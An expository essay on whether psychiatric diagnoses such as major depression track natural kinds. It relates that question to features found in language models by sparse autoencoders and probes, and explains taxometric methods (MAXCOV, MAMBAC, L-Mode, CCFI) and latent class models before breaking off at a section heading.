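# Whether Learned Concepts Track Real Kinds: Psychiatric Classification as a Test Case

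## What would it mean for a concept to track a real kind?

Psychiatric classification sorts mental disorders into diagnoses. American psychiatrists and much of the research world follow the American Psychiatric Association's *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM), which defines most disorders by checklists of symptoms. Psychiatrists and philosophers have argued for decades over whether these diagnoses name separate conditions, which would exist whether or not anyone had a word for them, or ranges on a continuum, as "tall" names a range of heights. Researchers who study the insides of artificial neural networks now face a similar problem. When they find a pattern in a network that seems to go with some concept, they have to work out what, if anything, the pattern stands for.

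Major depression shows the difficulty in psychiatry. The diagnosis requires at least five of nine symptoms over two weeks, including low mood or loss of interest. Since each patient meets more than half of the criteria, any two must share at least one, but as *Transdiagnostic Approaches to Mental Health Problems* points out, they may share only one. Suppose one patient has low mood, poor appetite, fatigue, guilt and insomnia. Another has lost interest in everything, is agitated, cannot concentrate, thinks about death and sleeps twelve hours a day. They share only the criterion of disturbed sleep, which one meets by sleeping too little and the other by sleeping too much. Because of such cases, *Methods for quantifying the heterogeneity of psychopathology* concludes that two people in a major depressive episode may not share a single symptom.

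How much this matters in practice depends a good deal on how one counts symptoms. The nine criteria alone give 227 ways to qualify for the diagnosis. Counting every sub-symptom and its direction (sleeping too little or too much) gives 16,400. *Problematic assumptions have slowed down depression research*, a 2015 review by the psychologist Eiko Fried, cites a count from a large American treatment trial in which 3,703 patients with the diagnosis had 1,030 different symptom profiles, and the most common profile covered only 1.8% of the patients. Profiles varied less in a community survey, *Understanding symptom profiles of depression with the PHQ-9 in a community sample*. Eight profiles covered 55.6% of the people who scored above the questionnaire's cut-off, and a quarter of them had all nine symptoms. But the questionnaire combines slowed movement and agitation into one item, which hides some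 of the variety.

Variety within a diagnosis would matter less if the diagnoses differed sharply from one another. *Poor Separation of Clinical Symptom Profiles by DSM-5 Disorder Criteria* suggests that they don't. The researchers excluded people who met criteria for both disorders in a pair and found that differences in symptom profiles ranged from 39.8% between anxiety and post-traumatic stress disorder to 45.6% between schizophrenia and autism. These differences were not much higher than those among people with the same diagnosis.

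The symptom counts can't show whether "major depression" names one thing. Influenza gives one person a fever and another only a cough, but it is still one disease because a virus causes both. We need a criterion other than symptoms for what counts as "one thing."

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. Suppose a researcher finds a direction in its internal numbers (explained below) along which the numbers move whenever the text sounds depressed. That direction might stand for depression, sadness, first-person complaint, or the vocabulary of online support forums, or it might be a blend of these that the researcher's method happened to produce. Here too, whether it tracks a real kind depends on what makes a grouping real.

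### Essences, clusters and purposes

Philosophers call a real grouping a natural kind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008), such a grouping follows divisions that exist in nature, whatever people happen to want or do. Natural kinds also support inference. Once a chemist knows that a lump of metal is gold, she can predict that it will dissolve in mercury and resist most acids without testing it. Almost everyone in the debate accepts both points, at least roughly, but they disagree about what in the world makes the inferences work.

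The oldest answer, essentialism, is that a concept tracks a real kind when the kind's members share an essence, a property that only they have and that explains their other common features. Gold's essence is its atomic number. Every gold atom has 79 protons, and the metal's colour and softness follow from its atomic structure. The standard psychiatric example is neurosyphilis, in which a single bacterium, *Treponema pallidum*, causes several sorts of psychiatric symptoms. If essentialism is the right standard, a diagnosis succeeds when researchers find the bacterium, gene or lesion that causes the symptoms. The symptoms then serve only as signs of that cause, and a laboratory test can overrule them.

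Very few diagnoses have succeeded in this way. Kendler, Zachar and Craver (2010), in *What kinds of things are psychiatric disorders?*, reject essences for psychiatric disorders because they have many interacting causes and fuzzy boundaries. This counts less against the diagnoses than it may seem to. As *The third wave of biological psychiatry* notes, the essentialist model also fails for atherosclerosis, hypertension and autoimmune disease, and few people conclude that those conditions are invented.

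The philosopher Richard Boyd proposed a looser standard in the late 1980s with biological species in mind. No property belongs to all dogs and only dogs, since a three-legged dog is still a dog and evolution can change any trait. Boyd described a kind as a homeostatic property cluster, a family of properties that tend to occur together because some make others more likely, because underlying mechanisms keep the whole set together, or both. People apply the kind's name to whatever has most of these properties. Common descent and interbreeding keep a species' properties together. In a disorder, the properties would be symptoms, and the mechanisms might be anything from brain chemistry to a vicious circle in which lost sleep causes fatigue and fatigue causes withdrawal (an idea that network models of symptoms develop at length).

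Tsou (2021), in *Philosophy of Psychiatry*, argues that schizophrenia is a cluster of this sort, held together by mechanisms that include excess dopamine activity in one brain pathway and deficient glutamate activity. Tsou also holds that a successful diagnosis must support predictions that go beyond its own checklist, such as how the illness will progress or which drug will help. Predicting low mood from a diagnosis of depression is worthless because low mood is already on the checklist, just as it is worthless to predict that Sally is a woman from the word "widow", since being a woman is part of the definition.

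Tsou thinks depression also passes this test, and cites as evidence that drugs acting on serotonin relieve it. This half of the case seems weaker to me.

Fried's review reports that antidepressants do no better than placebo for most patients. Even when a drug does help, its success is weak evidence about the cause, since aspirin relieves headaches that weren't caused by a lack of aspirin.

Cluster theory also leaves open how much members of a kind must share the same causal mechanisms. They cannot have to share every mechanism, because human blood types come from different genetic mechanisms within a single species, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* observes. If two groups of patients develop the same symptoms through different mechanisms, a psychiatrist may count one disorder with two causes or two disorders that look alike, and Boyd's definition does not settle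 which. Magnus (2014), in *NK≠HPC*, argues more generally that being a property cluster is neither necessary nor sufficient for being a natural kind, and that clusters are just one way in which the world can contain kinds.

Another objection applies specifically to people. Hacking (1991), in *On Boyd*, welcomed the theory of clusters but resisted extending natural kinds to kinds of people. Unlike electrons, people can learn how they are classified. They read about their diagnosis and sometimes come to behave as the description leads them to expect, until the description itself needs revising. Hacking called this a looping effect, and multiple personality is the usual example. Tsou replies that a label can change people without changing the kind, as when a diagnosis of HIV alters a person's life but doctors do not have to redefine HIV. This reply works for HIV, which a blood test detects whatever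 the patient believes, but it applies less easily to depression, for which doctors have no such test and rely largely on what patients tell them.

The psychologist Peter Zachar sets a different standard, that of practical kinds. A grouping is justified if it serves a purpose, even if nobody has shown that it follows a boundary in nature. Blood pressure, for example, varies continuously, and doctors diagnose hypertension above the level where treatment starts to do more good than harm. Major depression may be similar, with the five-symptom rule as a line across a range of moods. A definition succeeds if it does a stated job better than the alternatives would, such as identifying most of the people whom treatment will help without labelling too many who would have recovered anyway. The same definition could still be a poor guide in a search for genes. Kendler and colleagues object that members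 of a practical kind need not share any causes, which makes practical kinds a poor goal for a science that hopes to find shared causes. But whether a grouping serves its purpose is still a factual question. A trial can test whether people with four symptoms benefit from treatment.

Major depression fares differently under each of these standards. It fails as an essence, has a disputed claim to be a property cluster, and may do reasonably well as a practical kind. In *An Analysis of Objectivity in the Hierarchical Taxonomy of Psychopathology*, Aftab describes a thought experiment by Kendler and Zachar in which human history is rewound by 10,000 years and civilisation develops again. Diabetes and stroke would probably reappear in the medical books, because their biology would be evident to any careful observer. It is much less clear that the DSM's version of depression would. Aftab adds that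 when researchers group symptoms statistically, major depression does not come out as a coherent cluster. Low mood and loss of interest group with excessive worry in a broader dimension of distress.

### Discrete, real and useful

People arguing about diagnoses often conflate three properties that a grouping can have separately. A grouping is discrete if there are no intermediate cases between its members and everything else. It is real if it reflects how the world is arranged and supports inferences about its members. It is useful if it helps someone do something.

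Chemical elements have all three, which may be why they make a misleading model for everything else. No atom lies between chlorine, with seventeen protons, and argon, with eighteen. Some essentialists turn this into a requirement: if one kind shaded gradually into another, they argue, people would be drawing the line and not nature. Boyd's clusters need no gap. And the properties come apart easily enough in ordinary cases:

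- People born on an odd-numbered day of the month form a discrete group, since nobody is born on an intermediate one. The group supports no interesting inference and hardly anyone has a use for it.
- Two populations of deep-sea worm may differ in anatomy and descent and still interbreed where their ranges meet. The difference is real, but not discrete, and if no one has ever had reason to tell the worms apart it is not useful either.
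- "Footwear under $100", an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is useful to a shopper with a budget. The price limit comes from the shopper and corresponds to no division among shoes.

Disorders may well differ in the same way. *Clusters, lines and webs* describes a scheme by the psychologist Nick Haslam that allows for natural kinds with a known biological cause, discrete kinds, fuzzy kinds, practical kinds, and "non-kinds", which are only positions on several dimensions. Haslam finds disorders that fit each type. Taxometric analysis, psychiatry's main tool for detecting hidden categories, tests for discreteness. A negative result for depression would therefore count against a gap between depressed people and everyone else, but it would not show that depression is unreal or that doctors should stop diagnosing it.

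### What a concept in a model could be

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers, often several thousand, called an activation, for each word or piece of a word. One can think of an activation as a point in a space with one dimension for each number. A direction in that space is a fixed proportion among the numbers, such as three parts of the first to four parts of the second. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain a network's computations in terms people can follow, usually look for concepts in these directions. A feature is a candidate concept, consisting of a direction and a strength that varies from one text to the next.

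The working assumption behind much of this research is that an activation is a sum of features:

activation = (strength of feature 1 × direction of feature 1) + (strength of feature 2 × direction of feature 2) + …

In a toy model, activations have only two numbers, and three features have the directions A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.8). A passage of text produces the activation (1.2, 1.6), which equals both 2 × C and 1.2 × A plus 1.6 × B. If A corresponds to sadness, B to exhaustion and C to depression, the passage can be described as containing either depression alone or sadness and exhaustion together, and the arithmetic gives no reason to prefer either description.

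A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is one way to choose between such descriptions. It is a separate network that researchers train, without labels, to rebuild many recorded activations from a large dictionary of directions, using as few directions as possible for each. If C is in the dictionary, the SAE will tend to use 2 × C, since that takes one feature instead of two. Whether C gets into the dictionary depends on the dictionary's size and on how often sadness and exhaustion occur together in the training text. Real SAEs also leave some error, and people or other models name the features afterwards by looking at the passages where each one is strong. An SAE feature called "depression" could therefore be something the model uses as a unit, or a compact summary of two things that the model handles separately.

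To build a probe, a researcher starts with passages that people have labelled as depressed or not depressed, records the model's activations, and trains a simple classifier to predict the labels from them. In the toy model, the classifier might learn to multiply the first number by 0.6 and the second by 0.8 and add the results. For the activation (1.2, 1.6) this gives 2.0. A passage about sheer exhaustion, with the activation (0, 2.5), also gives 2.0. Depression questionnaires have the same problem, since two patients can reach the same total with different symptoms. A successful probe establishes that the activations contain enough information to recover the human label, but not that the model draws the same distinction or uses it.

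Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, proposes two conditions for a part of a model to represent a concept. The part must become active when instances of the concept appear, and removing or altering it must remove or change the concept's effect on the model's predictions. For the depression direction, a researcher would check that it is strong on depressed writing and weak elsewhere, then delete it from the activations and see whether the model gets worse at, say, continuing such writing plausibly. Freiesleben concludes that networks probably learn some human concepts and some non-human ones, and that the evidence for concepts in single neurons is weak. The weak evidence for single neurons does not seriously weaken the case for searching for directions, because a direction can spread over many neurons.

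Even finding a direction that meets both conditions does not show how the system uses the concept. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes finding which concepts are active in a system from finding what the system does with them. For example, the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active both in an instruction to kill humans and in an instruction not to. A depression direction might likewise be strongly active on a patient's diary, a textbook chapter, and the sentence "I have never been depressed in my life".

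Researchers also disagree about what "feature" should mean. Some reserve it for the basic steps of the network's own computation, the variables that would appear if the network were translated back into a readable program. Others apply it to any noticeable property of the input that the model represents and that can be turned up or down to change the model's behaviour. In many papers, a feature is in effect whatever the SAE returns. Two people arguing over whether a model has a depression feature may be using different definitions, so it helps to check this first.

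### How a model's concept can relate to a human one

The human concept of jade is known to be imperfect, because jewellers have long used one word for two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Suppose an image model has a feature that activates on pictures of stones. If it activates on the stones that people call jade and on no others, it matches the human concept. If it activates on anything green and polished, including glass, but not on white jade, the two concepts overlap and neither contains the other. If the model has separate features for jadeite and nephrite, and these predict hardness and chemical composition better than the word "jade" does, the model's concepts improve on the human one.

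A concept can cut across an established classification without being mistaken. Biologists who classify by ancestry put worms and fungi in different kingdoms, while ecologists group many worms and fungi together because they feed on dead matter. The philosopher John Dupré holds that both sorts of grouping can be real, since each follows genuine similarities among organisms and the choice between them depends on one's purpose. Other groupings that cut across established ones are mistakes. Freiesleben cites an image classifier that told huskies from wolves by the snow in the background, which worked only as long as snow was more common in photographs of one animal than the other.

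Calling a learned concept an improvement requires a standard outside both the model and the human vocabulary. Suppose a model's features divide depressed writing into two types. If the people who wrote the two types later respond to different treatments, the features capture a distinction that the diagnosis lacks. If one type comes from forums and the other from clinic notes, the features reflect a difference between sources. The features could look equally clear in either case, so telling the two cases apart takes formal tests as well as inspection.

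Three structures are easy to confuse here. The first is the structure of the world, meaning which symptoms occur together in people, what causes them, and whether there are gaps between the ill and the well. The second is the structure of human categories and language, including the DSM's checklists and the way patients, novelists and journalists write about low mood. The third is the structure of the model's representations. None of these has to match another. Severity of depression could vary smoothly across the population even though English speakers describe depression as something a person either "has" or doesn't. A model trained on English might then form a sharp category that matches how people write about depression but not how it varies among them.

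Freiesleben suggests that if networks develop the same concepts as humans, this would be a sign that humans form concepts by solving hard prediction problems and do not need an innate gift for finding natural kinds. The inference is weaker for a language model because its training text contains the word "depression" many thousands of times, along with textbooks that list the nine criteria and writing by patients who have read them. We would expect a model trained on such text to agree with the diagnosis even if psychiatrists had drawn the category badly. Evidence about the illness itself would have to come from facts that do not depend on the diagnostic vocabulary, such as who recovers, who relapses, and which treatment worked for whom.

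## How do taxometric methods test for a hidden category?

Taxometric analysis began in the 1960s, when the American psychologist Paul Meehl suspected that some psychiatric outpatients were "schizotypes", people with a disposition to schizophrenia, only a minority of whom ever develop the full illness. No laboratory test existed for the disposition, and experienced clinicians' estimates of the share of schizotypes among outpatients ranged from 10% to 90%. Meehl (1965), in *Detecting Latent Clinical Taxa by Fallible Quantitative Indicators Lacking an Accepted Criterion*, tried to work out from imperfect symptoms alone whether such a class existed and roughly how large it was.

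Meehl called a class of this kind a taxon, and everyone outside it is the complement. Roughly, the members of a taxon share a cause that other people lack, such as a gene or a germ, and as a result certain signs occur together more often than they would by chance. A set of people isn't a taxon just because someone has defined it. Meehl called the signs indicators. Each one makes membership more or less likely, but none of them defines it.

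Meehl noticed that physicians often change their minds about a sign before anyone has found the cause of the disease. They may decide, for example, that a supposedly decisive sign is unreliable. With no laboratory test to check the sign against, they can only have learned this from how it occurs together with the other signs. Taxometric methods make the same kind of inference mathematically.

### Why a histogram is not enough

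The obvious test for two groups is to plot everyone's scores and look for two humps. It can go wrong in both directions.

Suppose a sample contains two equally large groups whose scores follow bell curves of the same width, with averages 1.5 standard deviations apart. The combined plot still has a single hump, because two such curves leave a dip between them only when their averages are more than two standard deviations apart. Now suppose there are no groups and severity varies smoothly, but the questionnaire has ten yes-or-no questions about nearly the same level of severity. People a little below that level answer no to almost every question, and people a little above it answer yes to almost every question. The scores therefore pile up near zero and ten, and the plot has two humps.

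Meehl therefore looked at how the indicators vary together. Ruscio (2015), in *Taxometrics*, illustrates the idea with a familiar category, sex, and three indicators: height, voice pitch and nonverbal sensitivity (skill at reading other people's expressions and gestures). Women on average score higher than men on the last two. Suppose that pitch and sensitivity are unrelated among women alone, and also among men alone. They will still be correlated in a mixed sample, because women tend to be high on both and men low on both.

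If we now line everyone up by height and cut the line into ten slices, the shortest slice is nearly all women and the tallest is nearly all men, so pitch and sensitivity are unrelated in both. The correlation appears in the middle slices, where the sexes mix. A researcher who didn't know anyone's sex could still infer from this rise and fall in the correlation that the sample contained two groups.

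### The covariance of a mixture

Meehl's central result gives the size of the effect. The covariance of two indicators x and y is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. It is positive when people who score high on one tend to score high on the other, and zero when the two are uncorrelated.

In one slice of the sample, let p be the proportion of people who belong to the taxon. Let Dx be the taxon's average on x minus the complement's, and let Dy be the same difference on y. Adding a constant to everyone's score does not change a covariance, so we can set the complement's averages to zero, which makes the taxon's averages Dx and Dy.

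1. Within the taxon, x and y are uncorrelated, so the average of their product is Dx × Dy. Within the complement it is 0 × 0 = 0. Over the whole slice, the average product is therefore p × Dx × Dy.
2. The slice's average on x is p × Dx and its average on y is p × Dy. Multiplied together, these give p² × Dx × Dy.
3. Subtracting the second result from the first leaves

cov(x, y) = p(1 − p) × Dx × Dy

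If the groups differ by 2 on each indicator, a slice with 10% taxon members has a covariance of 0.1 × 0.9 × 2 × 2 = 0.36. With 50% it is 1.0, and with 90% it is 0.36 again. A slice that contains only one group has a covariance of zero. From mostly complement slices to mostly taxon slices, the covariance rises to a peak where the groups are equally mixed, then falls.

The derivation assumes local independence, meaning that indicators are unrelated to one another within each group, so group membership accounts for all of the covariance between them. This must also hold for the indicator used for slicing. If tall women had deeper voices than short women, the difference in pitch between the sexes would change from slice to slice, and the formula would no longer describe the curve. Meehl regarded local independence as an idealisation that real symptoms would meet only approximately.

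A dimension produces a different curve. Suppose each of three indicators is the sum of a person's position on a continuum and some random error, and that the positions and each error are normally distributed with a variance of 1. Slicing by the first indicator narrows the range of positions within each slice but does not eliminate it, because half of the indicator's variance is error. The remaining variance in position is 0.5 in every slice, so the covariance of the other two indicators is also 0.5, and the plot is a flat line.

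When the taxon is rare, the peak moves to the right-hand end of the curve, because taxon members make up half of a slice only far up the slicing indicator. If 10% of the sample belongs to the taxon and the groups differ by two standard deviations on the slicing indicator, the even mixture occurs among the highest-scoring 6% of the sample. With a taxon of 2%, it occurs among the highest 0.5%, which is three people in a sample of 600. The curve then either rises at the right-hand edge and never comes down, or does not rise at all.

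A continuum can also produce a rise at the edge. Many symptom scales are skewed, with most people near zero and a long tail of high scorers. Ruscio explains that scores in the higher slices of such a sample are more spread out, which by itself raises the covariance. Psychiatric researchers often face this ambiguity because most people do not have most symptoms.

### MAXCOV, MAXEIG, MAMBAC and L-Mode

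The procedure just described is MAXCOV, short for "maximum covariance". It needs at least three indicators. The researcher sorts the sample by one indicator (the input), divides the sample into slices, computes the covariance of two others (the outputs) in each slice, and plots the covariances in order. The researcher then repeats this with each of the other indicators as the input, so three indicators yield three curves.

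Researchers can also use the height of the curve to estimate the taxon's size. If the peak is 1.0, Dx × Dy must be 4, because p(1 − p) is 0.25 at the peak. A slice with a covariance of 0.36 then has p(1 − p) = 0.09, so 10% of the people in it are taxon members if it lies to the left of the peak and 90% if it lies to the right. Adding up the estimated members across all the slices gives the taxon's share of the sample, called its base rate.

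MAXEIG ("maximum eigenvalue") extends MAXCOV to many outputs at once. It replaces the separate slices with overlapping windows, each typically sharing 90% of its cases with the next. In each window, the researcher tabulates the covariances among all the outputs, with zeros in place of each output's own variance, and calculates the table's largest eigenvalue. This summarises how strongly the outputs vary together. With two outputs, it equals the absolute value of their covariance. With four outputs whose pairwise covariances are all 0.5, it is 1.5. When the eigenvalues are plotted across the windows, a taxon should again produce a peak, while a dimension should produce a fairly flat line.

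MAMBAC ("mean above minus below a cut") requires only two indicators. The researcher sorts people by the first, makes a cut near the bottom, and subtracts the average score on the second indicator below the cut from the average above it. The researcher then moves the cut up step by step, repeating the subtraction each time. If there is a taxon, each difference equals Dy times the gap between the taxon's share of the people above the cut and its share of those below.

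Suppose a sample contains two equal groups, the taxon and everyone else, and the taxon averages two standard deviations higher on both indicators. The sample is cut at a score on one indicator, and the people above and below the cut are compared on their mean score on the other. With a very low cut, hardly anyone below it belongs to the taxon and about half of those above it do, so the means differ by about 1.0 standard deviation. With the cut midway between the groups, 84% of those above it and 16% of those below it belong to the taxon, and the difference rises to 1.37. With a very high cut, the difference falls back to about 1.0.

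On a continuum, the MAMBAC curve is bowl-shaped because a cut near either end isolates a few extreme people, who tend to be extreme on the other indicator too. If two normally distributed indicators correlate at 0.5, people above and below a cut on one differ on the other by an average of 0.80 standard deviations when the cut is in the middle and 1.21 when it is two standard deviations out. The mathematics of MAMBAC took longer to settle than that of MAXCOV. The University of Minnesota's *Taxometrics using Coherent Cut Kinetics* (2014), an annotated list of Meehl's publications, notes that the early proofs that the curve's peak marks the best dividing line were invalid.

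L-Mode ("latent mode") uses factor analysis to combine all the indicators into one weighted score for each person, then plots a histogram of the scores. The histogram should have two humps if there is a taxon and one if there is a dimension. The combined score can reveal groups that no single indicator shows clearly. If four indicators each separate two groups by 1.5 standard deviations and are uncorrelated within them, their sum separates the groups by 3 standard deviations, enough for a clear dip between the humps. However, questionnaire items that all measure the same level of severity can still produce two humps in the combined score, even when there is no taxon.

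### Why several procedures must agree

Because any one of these curves can be misleading, Meehl insisted on comparing results that could have contradicted one another. One check in the 1965 report uses the whole sample. If the MAXCOV curve implies a base rate of 25% and a difference of 2 between the groups on each indicator, the covariance of the two indicators across the whole sample should be 0.25 × 0.75 × 2 × 2 = 0.75. The researcher can compare this figure with the actual covariance. Another check compares estimates of the base rate. Three indicators yield three MAXCOV curves and six MAMBAC curves, and each curve implies a base rate. If a taxon exists, these estimates should be similar. The formulas also produce estimates when there is no taxon, but then there is no reason to expect them to agree.

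Meehl used these checks to judge whether the data departed from the model enough to make the estimates untrustworthy. Meehl deliberately did not treat them as significance tests, which test for any departure at all, because no real symptoms are perfectly independent within groups and some departure was therefore taken for granted. Meehl later wrote that "No statistic is self-interpreting", and this applies to taxometrics too.

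Agreement between procedures is stronger evidence when they work differently. Ruscio and Wang (2022) point out in *Taxometric Analysis* that MAXCOV and MAXEIG give almost identical results, so running both adds almost nothing. Standard practice is to run one of them along with MAMBAC and L-Mode.

For decades, researchers judged by eye whether the curves had peaks, so their hopes could easily influence the result. Negative results were also hard to interpret, because a flat curve could mean either that the trait was dimensional or that the indicators were too weak to reveal a taxon. Researchers could therefore find a taxon, but could hardly ever conclude that a trait was dimensional.

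### Comparing the data with simulations

John Ruscio and colleagues proposed a remedy in 2007. The researcher generates two artificial data sets that resemble the sample, one with a dimensional structure and one with a categorical structure, and runs the same procedures on all three. The sample's curves are then compared with those from the artificial data rather than with textbook examples.

The dimensional version reproduces the sample's size, the number of indicators, the distribution of scores on each indicator, and the correlations between indicators. For the categorical version, the researcher provisionally sorts the real cases into two groups, perhaps by diagnosis, then reproduces the distributions and correlations within each group and merges the results. *Dimensional latent structure of internet gaming disorder symptoms in four representative surveys* is typical in scale, with two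 artificial populations of 100,000 cases each and 100 random samples from each population, all the same size as the real sample. Because both versions copy the skew of the real scores, a rise at the right-hand edge is no longer automatically evidence for a rare taxon. If skew alone explains the rise, it will also appear in the dimensional simulation.

The Comparison Curve Fit Index (CCFI) turns the comparison into a number. Ruscio, Carney and colleagues (2017), in *Using the Comparison Curve Fix Index (CCFI) in Taxometric Analyses*, give the calculation. At each point on the graph, one takes the vertical distance between the real curve and a simulated curve and squares it. The square root of the average of these squares is the root-mean-square residual (RMSR), which is a typical distance between the two curves. One computes it once for the dimensional simulation and once for the categorical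 one. Then

CCFI = RMSR(dimensional) ÷ (RMSR(dimensional) + RMSR(categorical))

If the real curve typically lies 0.15 from the dimensional simulation and 0.05 from the categorical one, the CCFI is 0.15 ÷ 0.20 = 0.75, which favours a taxon. A curve exactly on the dimensional simulation gives 0, one exactly on the categorical simulation gives 1, and equal distances give 0.5. Because the index measures only relative fit, distances of 1.5 and 0.5 would also give 0.75, even though the real curve would be far from both simulations. A researcher therefore still has to look at the graphs.

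Researchers are advised to average the CCFIs from the three procedures, read an average below .45 as dimensional and one above .55 as taxonic, and draw no conclusion in between. Ruscio reports that, on 100,000 artificial samples of known structure, this rule left 5.2% ambiguous and classified 99.4% of the rest correctly. A single cutoff at .50 classified 98.0% of all the samples correctly. More cautious researchers can widen the ambiguous range to .40 to .60.

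The middle range matters when the procedures disagree. Suppose MAMBAC gives .58, MAXEIG .42 and L-Mode .62. A researcher would report a category after running only L-Mode but a dimension after running only MAXEIG. The average of the three is .54, which falls in the middle range and supports neither conclusion.

The figure of 99.4% applies to data like those in the simulations. Ruscio and colleagues report that such studies typically use samples of 300 to 1,000, taxa that make up at least a tenth of the sample, and groups at least 1.25 standard deviations apart. Results can be much less clear under other conditions. In *Categories or dimensions?*, Toffalini, Calderan and colleagues (2026) simulated 1,000 samples of 2,000 people on a pure continuum and assigned diagnoses to the top 1%. The median CCFI was .47, inside the ambiguous range, and 95% of the values fell between .40 and .58. They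 suspect that correlations within the groups made the results ambiguous. The groups were also very unequal, since only about 20 people in each sample qualified for a diagnosis.

The simulation step also requires researchers to assume how large the taxon would be if it existed. They use this base rate to build the categorical data, and changing it can change the index. In *Dimensional psychotic experiences in adolescence*, specifying a base rate of 7% raised the CCFI from .14 to .32 for MAXCOV and from .19 to .41 for L-Mode. Both values stayed on the dimensional side, but the L-Mode value came much closer to the threshold for a categorical result.

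Researchers can compute a CCFI profile instead of relying on one guess at the base rate. They build categorical data for a series of base rates, from 2.5% to 97.5% in the current software, and plot the CCFI for each. If there is a taxon, the profile should peak near its true base rate. In one demonstration with a known taxon of 41.6%, the CCFI was highest at 40%. Ruscio and colleagues found that profiles estimated base rates better than the older formulas and also helped tell categories from dimensions.

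### What the data must satisfy

Ruscio and Wang list minimum requirements for the data. The last column below gives the main consequence of falling short.

| Requirement | Recommended minimum or limit | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Sample size | 300 people | Random variation distorts the curves |
| Taxon size | 50 members and 10% of the sample | The peak moves off the edge, and a real taxon can look like a dimension |
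| Indicator validity | A group difference of 1.25 standard deviations on each indicator | The peak is too low to see |
| Correlation within groups | No more than .30 | Extra covariance hides or tilts the peak |
| Values on each indicator | Four ordered values | Many people tie, and sorting them becomes partly arbitrary |

These limits are somewhat flexible, since strength in one respect can make up for weakness in another. Toffalini and colleagues note that the number of taxon members matters more than their percentage, so a large enough sample can compensate for a low base rate. In *Taxometric analysis with dichotomous indicators*, Ruscio found that even yes-or-no symptoms can work in MAXCOV if the sample is particularly large and the symptoms separate the groups well.

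Validity has a large effect because the group differences are multiplied together. The covariance peaks at 1.0 when both differences are 2, but at only 0.25 when both are 1, a peak that sampling error can easily hide. A weak input also fails to sort people by group, so every slice ends up with much the same mixture. Researchers often drop indicators that miss the standard. *Persistently ambiguous*, a 2026 study of suicidal thoughts, discarded two of the five items on one scale for this reason, and its results were still inconclusive.

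The effect of correlation within the groups is harder to judge. Suppose that x and y have a covariance of 0.6 among taxon members, perhaps because two questions have similar wording, and none in the complement. If the groups differ by 2 on both x and y, a slice with 90% taxon members has a covariance of 0.36 + 0.54 = 0.90, while a slice with 10% has only 0.42. This raises the right side of the curve and distorts estimates of the taxon's size.

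To check for this problem, researchers split the sample into provisional groups and compare the correlations within them to those in the whole sample. *Pothead or pot smoker?*, a study of cannabis dependence, put people with three or more of seven symptoms into one group and everyone else into the other. The average correlation between symptoms was .25 in the whole sample and .03 within each group, as the method requires. But part of the drop may come from how the groups were formed, because sorting people by their total number of symptoms lowers the correlations within groups whether or not there is a taxon. For instance, among people with exactly one of two symptoms, anyone who has the first must lack the second.

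Toffalini and colleagues argue that, on a continuum, it may be practically impossible for indicators to separate diagnosed from undiagnosed people strongly and yet be nearly uncorrelated within each group, because an indicator that separates the groups well must be closely tied to the underlying trait, and so to the other indicators. If so, dimensional data would tend to fail the entry requirements, and the data that passed would be disproportionately categorical. Their own review gives some reason to think the problem is less severe. It lists a community study of attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder that had group differences above 2.3 standard deviations and correlations within groups no higher than .23, and still produced a dimensional result.

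Statistical checks on the indicators cannot make up for a badly assembled sample. Because disorders are rare, researchers are tempted to combine patients from a clinic with people from the general population. Toffalini and colleagues also simulated this. They generated a single continuum, drew 1,000 people from the whole population, and added 1,000 more from the top 1%. The median CCFI was .88, and the lowest value in 1,000 repetitions was .80. The result is a pseudotaxon, an apparent category that comes from the sampling.

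In a sense, the procedures had worked correctly. The merged sample did have two clumps, because hardly anyone in between had been recruited. The error is to infer that the population is divided in the same way. Simulated comparison data don't prevent this error, because they are built from the same sample.

Taxometric procedures are also limited because they test only whether people fall into two groups or differ just by degree. They were not designed to count categories. A positive result still leaves room for mild and severe cases, since people may vary by degree within each group.

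### Latent class and mixture models

Taxometric analysis looks for a pattern that the scores should show if a hidden category exists, and it assumes little about the shape of their distribution. Other methods fit a complete statistical model to the data, estimating all its parameters together.

Latent class analysis is the simplest of them. It assumes that everyone belongs to one of a fixed number of hidden classes, that each class has its own probability for each symptom, and that the symptoms are independent within a class, which is local independence again. Suppose 30% of people are in a class where insomnia has a probability of .8 and fatigue .7, and 70% are in a class where the probabilities are .1 and .2. The model then predicts that .3 × .8 × .7 + .7 × .1 × .2 = 18.2% of people have both symptoms. If the two symptoms were unrelated in the population, only 10.85% would. The excess of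 7.35 percentage points equals .3 × .7 × .7 × .5, which is Meehl's formula, p(1 − p) times the two differences between the groups, with probabilities in place of averages.

Researchers know only how often each combination of symptoms occurs. A computer searches for the class sizes and symptom probabilities that make the observed combinations most likely, first with one class, then with two, three and so on. Researchers usually choose among the solutions using an index such as the Bayesian Information Criterion (BIC), which scores each model on how well it fits the data, with a penalty for each quantity estimated.

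The weakness of latent class models is that they can account for correlations between symptoms only through classes. If symptoms go together because they all reflect one continuum, the model can reproduce this only by dividing the continuum into pieces, such as mild, moderate and severe classes. Lubke and Neale found in simulations that latent class models can extract too many classes for this reason. Models that allow only continuous factors can make the opposite error, extracting too many factors when the population contains groups.

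Factor mixture models divide people into classes and also let them vary along one or more continuous factors within each class, so symptoms can be correlated within a class. A researcher can fit and compare models with one class and a factor, two classes and no factor, and two classes and a factor. In Lubke and Neale's simulations, this comparison usually identified the right structure, though success depended on how far apart the classes were and how many people each contained.

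However, such models require more assumptions. The researcher must specify the shape of the scores within each class, often a normal distribution, and a wrong choice can produce classes that don't exist. For example, a single skewed population may fit better as two overlapping bell curves than as one. Lubke and Miller (2014), in *Does nature have joints worth carving?*, recommend choosing among taxometrics, clustering and mixture models based on what the researcher already knows about the symptoms. They also show that the results of all three depend on which symptoms and which people are in the data.

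Merging samples can also produce false clusters in a full statistical model. Toffalini and colleagues ran a Gaussian mixture model, which treats the data as a blend of bell-shaped clusters, on the same simulated continuum. When they added the separately recruited patients, BIC favoured two clusters over one by a median of 549 points, an overwhelming margin. When they drew everyone from a single population, it favoured one cluster by about 30.

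## What have taxometric studies found about mental disorders?

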